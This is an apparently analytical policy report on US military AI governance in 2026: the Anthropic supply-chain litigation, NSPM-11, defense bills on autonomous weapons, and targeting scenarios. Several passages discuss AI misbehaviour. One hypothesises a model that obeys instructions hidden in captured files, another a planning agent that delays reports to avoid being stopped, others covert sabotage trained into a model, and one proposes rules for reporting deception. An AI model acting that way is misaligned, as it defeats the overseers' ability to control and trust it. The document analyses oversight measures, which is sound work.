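The Pentagon's formal case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and identified the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use.

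The government dropped its first warning during the litigation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it has no technical way to reach a model once the department has deployed it. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that real-time access wasn't its true concern. It argued instead that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into the next version. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum set a general rule against vendors shutting off the government's AI.

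The revised worry is worth taking seriously because the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release, so it has to keep accepting new behavior that a company has trained. Before a new Claude model goes into use, the department and cloud providers test it on prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. These tests would probably catch a model that refused one in five targeting requests, but they could easily miss a model that gave slightly worse advice on one rare kind of mission, whether or not its developer intended this.

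But this worry applies equally to every other company that trains language models, so excluding Anthropic does little to reduce it. Anthropic's open refusal is also weak evidence that it planned secret sabotage, because a company that meant to rig its model could have signed the clause and said nothing. Lin concluded that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained why it rejected the terms.

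### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon used two laws to exclude Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief. Challenges under the two laws went to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases, both on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct at issue | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also covers a person who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
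| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that section 3252 covers covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The same two exclusions had applied for two years while officials praised Claude and raised no supply-chain concerns. After the designation, agencies including the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The Pentagon's own rules required its intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided the assessment instead. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose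 another AI vendor.

The D.C. Circuit had already declined to suspend the other designation in April. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. The court upheld the designation in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He answered the argument that Anthropic had no kill switch by saying that the company shapes Claude when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

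The rulings are legally compatible because the statutory definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. Their accounts of the facts are harder to reconcile. Katsas attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, while Lin attributed it mainly to the company's public criticism. Lin's explanation better fits the statements by Hegseth and Trump, who both focused on the company's attitude and ideology. But the refusal clearly mattered too, because Hegseth had tied his ultimatum to the contract term.

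The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could affect models more than the "any lawful use" clause does. If training a model to decline a lawful task counts as manipulating it to deny its function, a developer that builds refusals into a military model risks exclusion, even if it discloses them all to the buyer. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts. A later court could still confine the ruling to cases where a supplier also rejects a contract term.

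Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

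As of 5 December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law appears to remain in force. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon might not return to Claude, because neither court has questioned the department's freedom to buy from someone else. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was already well into replacing Claude.

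### The terms other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reported to be part of that agreement as "safety theater". His judgment needs independent support because OpenAI was a rival that had just gained from Anthropic's exclusion.

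A safety layer is usually software that checks what goes into or comes out of a model. If it can block a lawful request and the Pentagon can't switch it off, OpenAI has a stronger limit than Anthropic's, which existed only in writing. If the Pentagon can switch it off, the layer may prevent accidents but doesn't restrain a determined user. A contract with the "any lawful use" clause could therefore leave the supplier with considerable influence over the model's behavior, or with almost none.

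Anthropic was one of several AI companies willing to do military work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close relationships between the military and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, based on records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which continued to work with the Pentagon, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

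Companies can also limit their role one project at a time, as Google and OpenAI did in the drone swarm contest. This works for a product with a known purpose, but much less well for a general model on GenAI.mil, because the developer doesn't know what three million users will ask for.

Vincent's September report also mentions early deployments of "military-tuned" versions of the most advanced commercial models, which suggests that some suppliers are changing their models as well as their terms of service. But the January strategy can't fully explain this, since the Pentagon was already using Claude Gov in March 2025.

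### When a contract cites the buyer's own directive

A supplier that can't get its own exclusions into a contract might cite the Pentagon's rules instead. For example, a clause could read "the model shall not direct autonomous weapons where Directive 3000.09 requires human control". The supplier would then be relying on the directive to restrain the buyer, which reverses the directive's usual role.

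Such a clause would exclude less than it seems to, because the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack and may not cover software that only recommends targets.

The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, and the President ordered a review of it in June 2026. If the contract refers to the directive "as amended", a new version could loosen the limit immediately without the supplier's consent. If the contract cites the January 2023 text by date, that wording could still bind the Pentagon as a contract term after the directive is replaced. A supplier should therefore insist on citing the date. Even then, the Pentagon would be the first to interpret words such as "appropriate", and the supplier would probably have to go to court to contest its reading.

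Either version would be difficult to enforce. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never learn of a breach. To detect one, it would need the right to inspect usage logs, or a cleared official who could inspect them on its behalf.

The supplier would get a firmer limit by writing the rule out in full, such as "the model shall not start an attack unless an operator has approved the target". The Pentagon couldn't change that sentence without the supplier's agreement, and an investigator could check the logs against it. But the rule would also prohibit some lawful attacks, and officials must reject that kind of restriction under the January memorandum.

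## The June 2026 presidential memorandum and the bills in Congress

On 5 June, three months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It sets binding rules for AI at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that do national security work. It lists the properties their AI must have and bars suppliers from keeping the power to switch it off. Meanwhile, Congress was drafting its own rules, mostly on weapons, for the annual defense bill.

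### Four properties

The memorandum requires agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement covers much more than Directive 3000.09, because it applies to planning software and language models even when they aren't weapons. The table paraphrases the memorandum's definitions and adds an example test for a self-driving supply truck.

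| Property | Definition | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | The truck completes 500 runs on dry roads |
| Robustness | It keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions | The truck repeats the runs in snow |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives | Officers rank safety above speed, and the truck chooses different routes |
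| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed | A supervisor sees the truck leave its route and brings it back |

Controllability is broader than the Pentagon's 2020 principle that AI should be governable, because "corrective action" can include repairing or redirecting a system as well as switching it off. But the definition doesn't specify who acts or how quickly. An office that read the truck's logs once a week and then requested a software fix could plausibly call the truck controllable.

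Steerability is the only one of the four that concerns what happens inside the system. The definition does not specify whose objectives count, so a model that anyone with a password can direct to any purpose is as steerable as one that follows only its commander. "Internal behavior" is also unclear, since it might mean the computations inside a neural network or only the habits a model learns in training.

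The memorandum contains no thresholds, and the words "designed to be" weaken the rule further, because a supplier could design a truck to be controllable and still deliver one that doesn't respond to its supervisor. No supplier could fail the rule until an official writes a number into a contract, which may happen. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expected the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, told Breaking Defense that he didn't see "a dramatic break" with earlier policy and that the text emphasized the right things about testing, steerability and controllability.

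### The rule against vendor shut-off

The memorandum's firmest requirement is that agencies ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval.

The rule concerns what a company can do, so a promise may not satisfy it. A company that runs a model in its own data center can still cut the military off, even if its contract forbids this. The surest way to remove that ability is to put the model on servers that the government controls and the company can't reach. Anthropic's Claude Gov already worked this way, so it would probably have met this part of the rule. A developer that serves its model only from its own computers would have to change how it delivers it.

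The sentence could mean that a vendor may disable a system with government approval, or that approval applies only to modifications and no vendor may have the power to disable a system at all. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) supports the first reading. It also omits the word "materially", and without that word the rule would cover every small correction. The memorandum is the binding text, but it doesn't define "materially". Even adding one phrase to a safety filter could be a material change if a targeting staff uses that phrase every day.

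The rule is harder to apply to new versions. A company that declines to supply its next model hasn't disabled the old one, though the old one will gradually become outdated. A model that has refused certain tasks since delivery hasn't changed either. Officials could still argue that its refusals "prevent use" of the system, much as the D.C. Circuit later read the word "manipulate" in the supply-chain law.

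### Terminations

The memorandum also orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The order also covers subcontractors. Officials may end a contract for default, which means the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault by the supplier.

The word "repeatedly" suggests that one refusal isn't enough. But besides the rule on shut-off, the policies also cover reliability and ban embedding "ideological bias", so a company could in principle lose its contracts over how its model answers questions about politics. The memorandum doesn't specify who decides that a pattern exists or how a company can contest the finding.

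Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for purposes such as testing or sharing intelligence on threats. They must report each one in writing to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the vendor rule as a ban on kill switches, with termination as the last resort. Termination is an odd remedy when the military depends on a product, because the military would then lose the product.

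### What the memorandum commissioned

Agencies must prioritize research on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This order has no deadline or budget, although most of the others have deadlines of 90 or 120 days.

| Document | Due in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Update of Directive 3000.09 | 3 September | Not specified |
| Policy on governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | Not specified |
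| Annex on sensitive issues | 3 September | Classified |
| Plan for computing resources, including an AI test range | 3 September | Not specified |
| Joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices | 3 October | After review by White House officials |
| Standard methods for testing and validating AI | 3 October | After review, "where appropriate" |

As of 5 December 2026, no updated directive appears to be public. It is unclear how many of the other documents exist, because officials could have finished several without publishing them.

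The testing methods matter most to developers because they could supply the missing thresholds. For example, the methods might define controllability as the share of trials in which a supervisor notices a planted fault and corrects it within a minute. The Pentagon shares the task of developing the methods with the National Security Agency's director and the Director of National Intelligence. Given those agencies' work, the methods may focus more on protecting models from spies and hackers than on models that misbehave on their own.

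### When the developer finds the fault

Suppose a developer discovers that its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in the documents it reads, so an enemy could plant a false order in a captured file. The developer could repair or withdraw its commercial version that night, but if the military depends on the model, the developer has to tell the government and wait. An official may be slow to answer, or may decide that the staff can't do without the model and keep using it. Because the government controls the model, the company that best understands the fault can't fix it on its own initiative. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* called the restriction on vendors the memorandum's most striking provision.

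The administration argues that earlier policy encouraged a dependence on single vendors that "left our warfighters exposed". Losing a tool in the middle of an operation can also kill people. A company in California doesn't know which operations are under way, and it might shut a tool down for commercial or political reasons. An adversary who broke into the company could use the same remote connection the company would use for a shutdown, and the rule names adversaries as well as vendors.

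The objection is that the government may keep using a model it shouldn't, and nobody outside could intervene. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for preventing it. But a supplier that suspected a breach could not itself stop the system, and the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

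The administration's argument is convincing on remote shutdown but weaker on repairs. The memorandum doesn't prevent an agency from approving some repairs in advance. A contract could let the developer install agreed kinds of security fixes immediately and give officials 12 hours to answer an urgent warning about anything else. The memorandum requires neither term, and it doesn't require developers to report faults.

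### The 2026 defense act

Congress usually passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so members add policies to it that might not pass alone. The 2026 act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Few of them describe how an AI system should behave, but they require the Pentagon to write rules that might do so.

Section 1533 requires a team under the Pentagon's AI office to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance standards, testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles. Congress set no passing scores. The framework is due by June 2027, and assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release, so it may adopt and replace several generations before assessing any under the framework.

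A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer. For example, a tool that 40 officers use to choose targets could be exempt from the assessment required for a popular memo-writing program.

Section 1513 is more likely to bind suppliers. The Pentagon must write a security framework against dangers such as tampering and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. It must then apply the framework to contractors through the defense procurement regulations or by similar means. The section also requires officials to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

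Another provision requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that approach general human ability, by 1 April 2026. The committee's report, due on 31 January 2027, must propose guardrails to maintain "appropriate human decision-making". The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and as of 30 June 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up.

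Congress has also been asking for more information about Directive 3000.09. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to it. The 2025 act requires annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act added the duty to report waivers.

### The Senate committee's weapons rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much more detailed text for the 2027 act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted it. The text also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat.

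The committee kept the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It then listed what the systems must provide. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Subject | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Human operators can supervise the system | An operator can see a drone's position and task |
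| Intervention | There is a way to intervene or terminate | The drone obeys an "abort" command |
| Fail-safe | A mechanism enables manual control | Sailors can aim a ship's gun by hand if its software fails |
| Monitoring | The people in control get adequate data | A display shows which drones have stopped reporting |
| Records | The system keeps the data and logic behind its choice of targets | A log holds the image that led a drone to choose a truck |

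These requirements are closer to a specification than anything in Directive 3000.09, but how strictly they bind developers depends on the qualifiers. In the version of Kelly's bill that Congress published, similar requirements apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and those on supervision and intervention apply only "when appropriate given system design". A company that built a missile with no data link could argue that its design made intervention inappropriate. If that argument succeeded, the requirement would bind only developers who had chosen to include a link.

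The fail-safe rule has a similar problem. Kelly's bill calls for manual control when an autonomous system is degraded, jammed or spoofed. This suits a gun with a crew beside it. But if an enemy jams a drone 200 miles away, nobody can take manual control, and the sensible fail-safe might be for it to fly home.

Records are easier to require than explanations. A drone can store the image it captured and the score its software gave each object, but a neural network's "logic" may consist of millions of multiplications that no investigator can follow. A weapon that destroys itself on impact would also have to transmit its records before impact, which could reveal its position.

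The bill from Coons and Reed adapts and strengthens the Pentagon's governable principle. It would require "a means for human intervention" to disengage or deactivate a system that shows "unintended or illegal behavior" (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). The bill would therefore require that a person be able to stop the system, which the principle does not. Neither sets a time limit.

The Senate text would also write the directive's review process into law. The Pentagon's chief tester, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds, would have to ensure that systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. A new repository would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because a drone that almost attacks an ambulance reveals the same fault as one that does, and near misses are usually more common.

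The committee's bill would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee didn't adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the bill would bar lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and would bar using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. These two provisions cover roughly the same subjects as the two exclusions that Anthropic refused to give up.

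If Congress enacted these rules, the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause would no longer cover uses of AI that broke them, and suppliers wouldn't need their own exclusions for those uses. The monthly board that removes barriers to AI couldn't waive the rules, because it can't waive statutory requirements. But the protection would depend on how the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is interpreted, and the Pentagon would still interpret it first. The committee also didn't address the directive's waiver for urgent military need, and Basumallik and colleagues consider it unclear whether that waiver would survive.

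Elsewhere in the bill, the committee proposes a robotics and autonomous systems command whose responsibilities would include "doctrine development". Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command leaves open whether that command would have this responsibility.

### Reporting deception

The provision closest to alignment researchers' concerns is in a section on insider threats. Section 1634 of U.S. Congress' *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's defense bill, would require large AI contractors to report "any materially concerning model behavior" to the Secretary. The listed examples are "evasion of safeguards, deceptive behavior, unauthorized autonomous action" and a material increase in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A later item covers serious security risks from a model's "misalignment", which the section doesn't define.

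The duty would apply to a contractor that has, or is seeking, at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. It would also cover a contractor that builds on a model from such a developer, and the Secretary could require that contractor to get the necessary information from the developer. That could be difficult if the contractor downloaded the model and has no agreement with the company that trained it.

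The contractor would have to submit the information with its bid and certify every 90 days that it was still accurate. It would have 72 hours to notify the Secretary after learning of an acute national security risk, and the Secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. The section doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

Suppose a supplier found that its planning agent delayed reports so that a supervisor wouldn't stop it. The supplier would have to report this as deceptive behavior if it could materially affect the Pentagon's work. The section wouldn't require the supplier to fix the agent or forbid the Pentagon to use it. But it would give officials the warning that the June memorandum lacks, so they would know about the problem and could approve a repair.

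The weakness is that a company can report only what it finds. Because companies submit the disclosures with their bids, a developer that tests thoroughly for deception and finds some could lose the contract to one that barely tested. The section sets only a minimum for the regulations, so the Secretary could reduce this risk by requiring every bidder to run the same tests.

### The House text and the separate bills

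The House Armed Services Committee approved its own defense bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk. Its text on autonomous weapons is much looser than the Senate committee's. It would give the Pentagon a year after enactment, rather than the President's 90 days, to update its policy, including Directive 3000.09. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and terminates a use of force. These procedures concern people, so the Pentagon could probably adopt them by changing its orders, without asking a developer to change a product.

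Other members introduced separate bills. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes one by Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, except in missile defense. Oversight alone would meet this requirement, so a human wouldn't have to approve every attack.

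For five years, the same bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI. This is one of the few proposals that would force a change in the software, because a targeting program would have to show the officer which photograph or radio intercept to check. An officer who relied only on the program's confidence score would break the rule. Deciding what counts as a non-AI source is difficult. If software has sharpened a satellite photograph or picked it out of 10,000 others, a commander who looks at it is still relying partly on AI.

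Two Senate bills address software that only recommends targets and so may fall outside Directive 3000.09. The *SAM AI Bill* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) includes intelligence support for lethal targeting and some decision-support tools among "high-consequence" uses of AI. The *HALO Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) sets design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, prioritize or attack targets, and provides for individuals accountable for each system. Its wording still applies only to systems that count as weapons, so a planning tool that passed its list of targets to a separate missile battery might not be covered.

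Kelly's original bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (Office of Senator Kelly, 2026), would also help developers learn what the Pentagon expects. It would require the chief tester to publish standards for AI in autonomous weapons, with benchmarks for reliability, robustness and how well people and machines work together. A company could then test its product against those standards before bidding.

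### Status in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, Congress does not appear to have agreed on a final 2027 act, so none of these provisions is law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a version passed by the full House with a Senate version that had cleared only committee by mid-October. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reports that members were still contesting other parts of the bill on 12 November.

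The Senate rules on human control have a reasonable chance of becoming law, because the committee's Republican majority put them in its own draft. Negotiators could instead keep the ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which members of both parties proposed in 2023, but replace the detailed list of controls with the House's order to update the policy. The Pentagon would then again decide how much of that list to require of its suppliers.

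## What the documents require, compared

The table compares the rules and programs, and its last column shows whether a supplier could fail or lose a contract over the wording. The Senate committee's defense bill isn't law. A vote to move toward debating it failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

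| Document | Autonomy | Override | Predictability | Whom it binds | Could a supplier fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senior review for most weapons that choose their own targets | Clear procedures to switch functions off, with no time limit | Realistic tests against enemies who adapt | Pentagon offices | Only if a contract repeats the rule |
| Pentagon AI principles (2020) | No limit | Ability to disengage or deactivate | Well-defined uses, with testing | The Pentagon | No |
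| NATO AI principles (2021) | No limit | Steps "such as" deactivation | Much the same | NATO and its members, as a commitment | No |
| JSP 936 (UK, 2024) | No banned class; riskier projects need higher approval | Staff withdraw a system that misbehaves | The team sets limits and tests at their edges | Ministry of Defence staff | Yes, if the team's targets are in the contract |
| China's UN paper (2022) | High autonomy is acceptable under human control | People can suspend a weapon at any time | Learning by itself in use is one mark of an unacceptable weapon | Nobody | No |
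| Published PLA tenders | Some seek drones that need little intervention | No stop command in the published examples | Accuracy and error rates | The winning bidder | Yes, on accuracy |
| US combat aircraft software | The pilot sets the task and the software chooses the tactics | Not public | Pilots' feedback affects the license fee | Suppliers | Yes, on the software interface |
| US swarm challenge (2026) | A human is "the ethical decision maker" | Software understands "hold position" | The display shows lost links | Companies that enter | Yes, by elimination |
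| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | Any lawful use | None | Benchmarks for "objectivity" | Pentagon offices | Yes, over its usage policy |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | No limit | People can monitor and correct; vendors can't shut systems off | Reliable and robust, without thresholds | National security agencies | Yes, on shut-off, once a contract includes the rule |
| Senate committee's bill (2026) | Appropriate human judgment; no AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | A way to intervene or terminate | Realistic tests and a record of incidents | The Pentagon, if enacted | Only through later contracts |

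The clearest wording on how people can stop a machine is in documents that bind only governments or bind no one. The terms that can already cost a supplier money if it fails to meet them mostly concern accuracy, software interfaces and permission to use the product. A developer can learn a lot from these terms about what buyers want a system to do, but little about how it should respond to a person who wants it to stop. The rows on Chinese tenders and American combat aircraft cover only public material, and the contracts may contain more.

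Few of the texts set an upper limit on autonomy. When the Pentagon released its current directive, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Senate committee's bill and China's UN paper do set limits, but narrow ones.

### A munition, a dead link and scattered tanks

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft reports six enemy tanks on a road. An officer selects that formation as the target and launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds its target, then dives into it and explodes. By the time it arrives, 20 minutes after the report, its radio link has failed and the tanks have scattered. Its camera shows a single tank beside a wood, two kilometers from the road. The munition could attack that tank, search for the others, keep circling, or end the attack, perhaps by crashing in an empty field.

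Of the rules now in force, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 comes closest to an answer. Because the munition can't ask an operator for input, the directive's clause on time and area would require it to end the attack if it couldn't stay within the limits the officer intended. If the officer allowed 40 minutes and a ten-kilometer square, the munition is still within both limits. The tanks' scattering matters only if the officer also meant the attack to depend on their staying together. The directive lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, so engineers have to plan for a lost communications link, but it doesn't specify what the weapon should do when that happens.

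The need for senior review also depends on whether the tank beside the wood still belongs to the "specific target group" that the officer selected. If it does, the munition is carrying out the officer's decision. If it doesn't, a munition designed to attack it is choosing its own targets, and so generally needs senior review. The software can't confirm which case applies, because the munition's sensors never detected the original formation. One tank beside a wood is a weak match for the report, while six tanks on the same road would have been a strong one. According to Just Security, a search for scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible if the search led to an unlawful attack.

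The Department of Defense's 2012 version seems firmer. If certain weapons on "unmanned platforms" lost contact with their operators, they could not attack targets that no operator had selected. But the same paragraph listed munitions separately from platforms, so a manufacturer could have argued that a loitering munition was exempt.

Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has the fullest answer. It would revive the 2012 rule for any weapon that "is, or is part of, an unmanned platform" and bar the munition from widening its own set of targets without explicit human authorization. The munition could attack a tank that the officer had selected, but it couldn't look for substitutes. The bill doesn't specify how certain the identification must be.

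The Senate committee's requirement for a way to intervene depends on a working communications link. The bill it largely follows, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) by Coons and Reed, repeats the directive's clause on ending an attack and leaves the same gap.

The other American texts and NATO's principles give less guidance on what a munition should do when it loses its link. The Pentagon and NATO principles envisage deactivating the munition, and NSPM-11 requires corrective action, but nobody can do either without a link. The memorandum also requires robustness, which means keeping up performance outside the intended operating conditions and could even favor an attack. The January strategy adds no restriction, since attacking an enemy tank is normally lawful. The swarm challenge requires a display that would tell the operator she had lost contact,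 but it doesn't specify what the munition should do next. The Air Force has announced no rule on lost links for its combat aircraft.

JSP 936 leaves the team that buys the munition to decide what it should do if its link fails. A careful team would have decided this when it set bounds on the weapon's behavior, though another team could decide differently. By the standard in China's 2022 paper, the munition became unacceptable when its link failed, because nobody could suspend it. Neither the paper nor the published examples of PLA tenders specify what the munition should do next.

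Weapons already in use differ in how much operators control targeting. According to Just Security, the quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight after losing their signal, but operators had chosen the target groups. Russia's V2U munition can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved.

A buyer could close the gap with one sentence: "Without a link, the munition shall attack only if it detects at least four tanks within 300 meters of one another and within five kilometers of the reported position." Testers could use decoys to check whether a supplier's munition passes or fails. But an enemy who learned of the rule could protect its tanks by jamming the link and spreading the tanks out.

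### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

Suppose an agent built on a language model reads drone reports, radio intercepts and satellite images, and gives an artillery officer a ranked list of 50 targets. The officer approves targets from the list and a gun crew fires at them.

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover the agent if the Pentagon treats it as separate from the guns. If the Pentagon treats the agent as part of the artillery system, it has to meet the design and testing rules for semi-autonomous weapons. The 2023 text requires several tests of weapon systems with AI, so NOTUS was too sweeping when it reported that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific ways to test it. The NOTUS description may well be true of this agent, however.

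CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should count targeting software as an autonomous weapon. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does without an operator, not by its physical form. Drones now conduct roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and software increasingly coordinates them. CSIS expects this software to soon select targets and order attacks without an operator's approval. A rule that covered only the drones would then miss the software making those decisions. CSIS would therefore extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one. The paper also urges the Pentagon to start experimenting with autonomy now.

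That definition would not cover the agent in the example, because an officer comes between the list and the guns. But CSIS also writes that the directive would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This much wider definition would cover the agent in the example, and perhaps a program that schedules ammunition deliveries.

The best reason to include the ranking agent is that human approval can become cursory. An officer who approves 50 targets in two minutes spends less than three seconds on each, so the agent's ranking largely determines what the guns hit.

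The main objection is that a list is not an attack. Calling the agent an autonomous weapon could encourage officers to believe the machine had made the decision, and make it harder to hold them responsible. The wider version would also overload the senior reviewers. The Pentagon wants new AI models within 30 days of release, so the two reviews would either delay the software or become a formality.

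Opponents could also argue that other rules are enough. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that Horowitz gave this reason for leaving cyber systems out of the directive. The argument is weaker for targeting software, because NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure such software is controllable but sets no standard for human judgment over the use of force.

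Some bills are written to cover such software without calling it a weapon. The bill by Coons and Reed would require reviews of any "artificial intelligence capability" before prototyping and again before fielding, with each approval lasting three years. But its exceptions include systems "that are not weapon systems", so it seems to cover the ranking agent in one section and exempt it in another. Some of its criteria also make little sense for the agent, which can't "complete engagements" within a geographic area. The House bill that Axios described would instead require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that isn't AI. This would probably help the officer with three seconds per target more than relabeling the software would, because it would force a slower pace.

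The Pentagon could make a smaller change by declaring that software that suggests or ranks targets is part of the semi-autonomous weapon it serves. A target-ranking agent would then have to meet the design and testing rules but would not need the senior review. This seems better than either of CSIS's versions because it covers the agent without treating it as something that attacks.

### How the requirements match alignment properties

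Several of these requirements resemble properties that alignment researchers want, but the match is partial because the requirements cover what testers can observe, and alignment properties have to hold even in situations that nobody tests.

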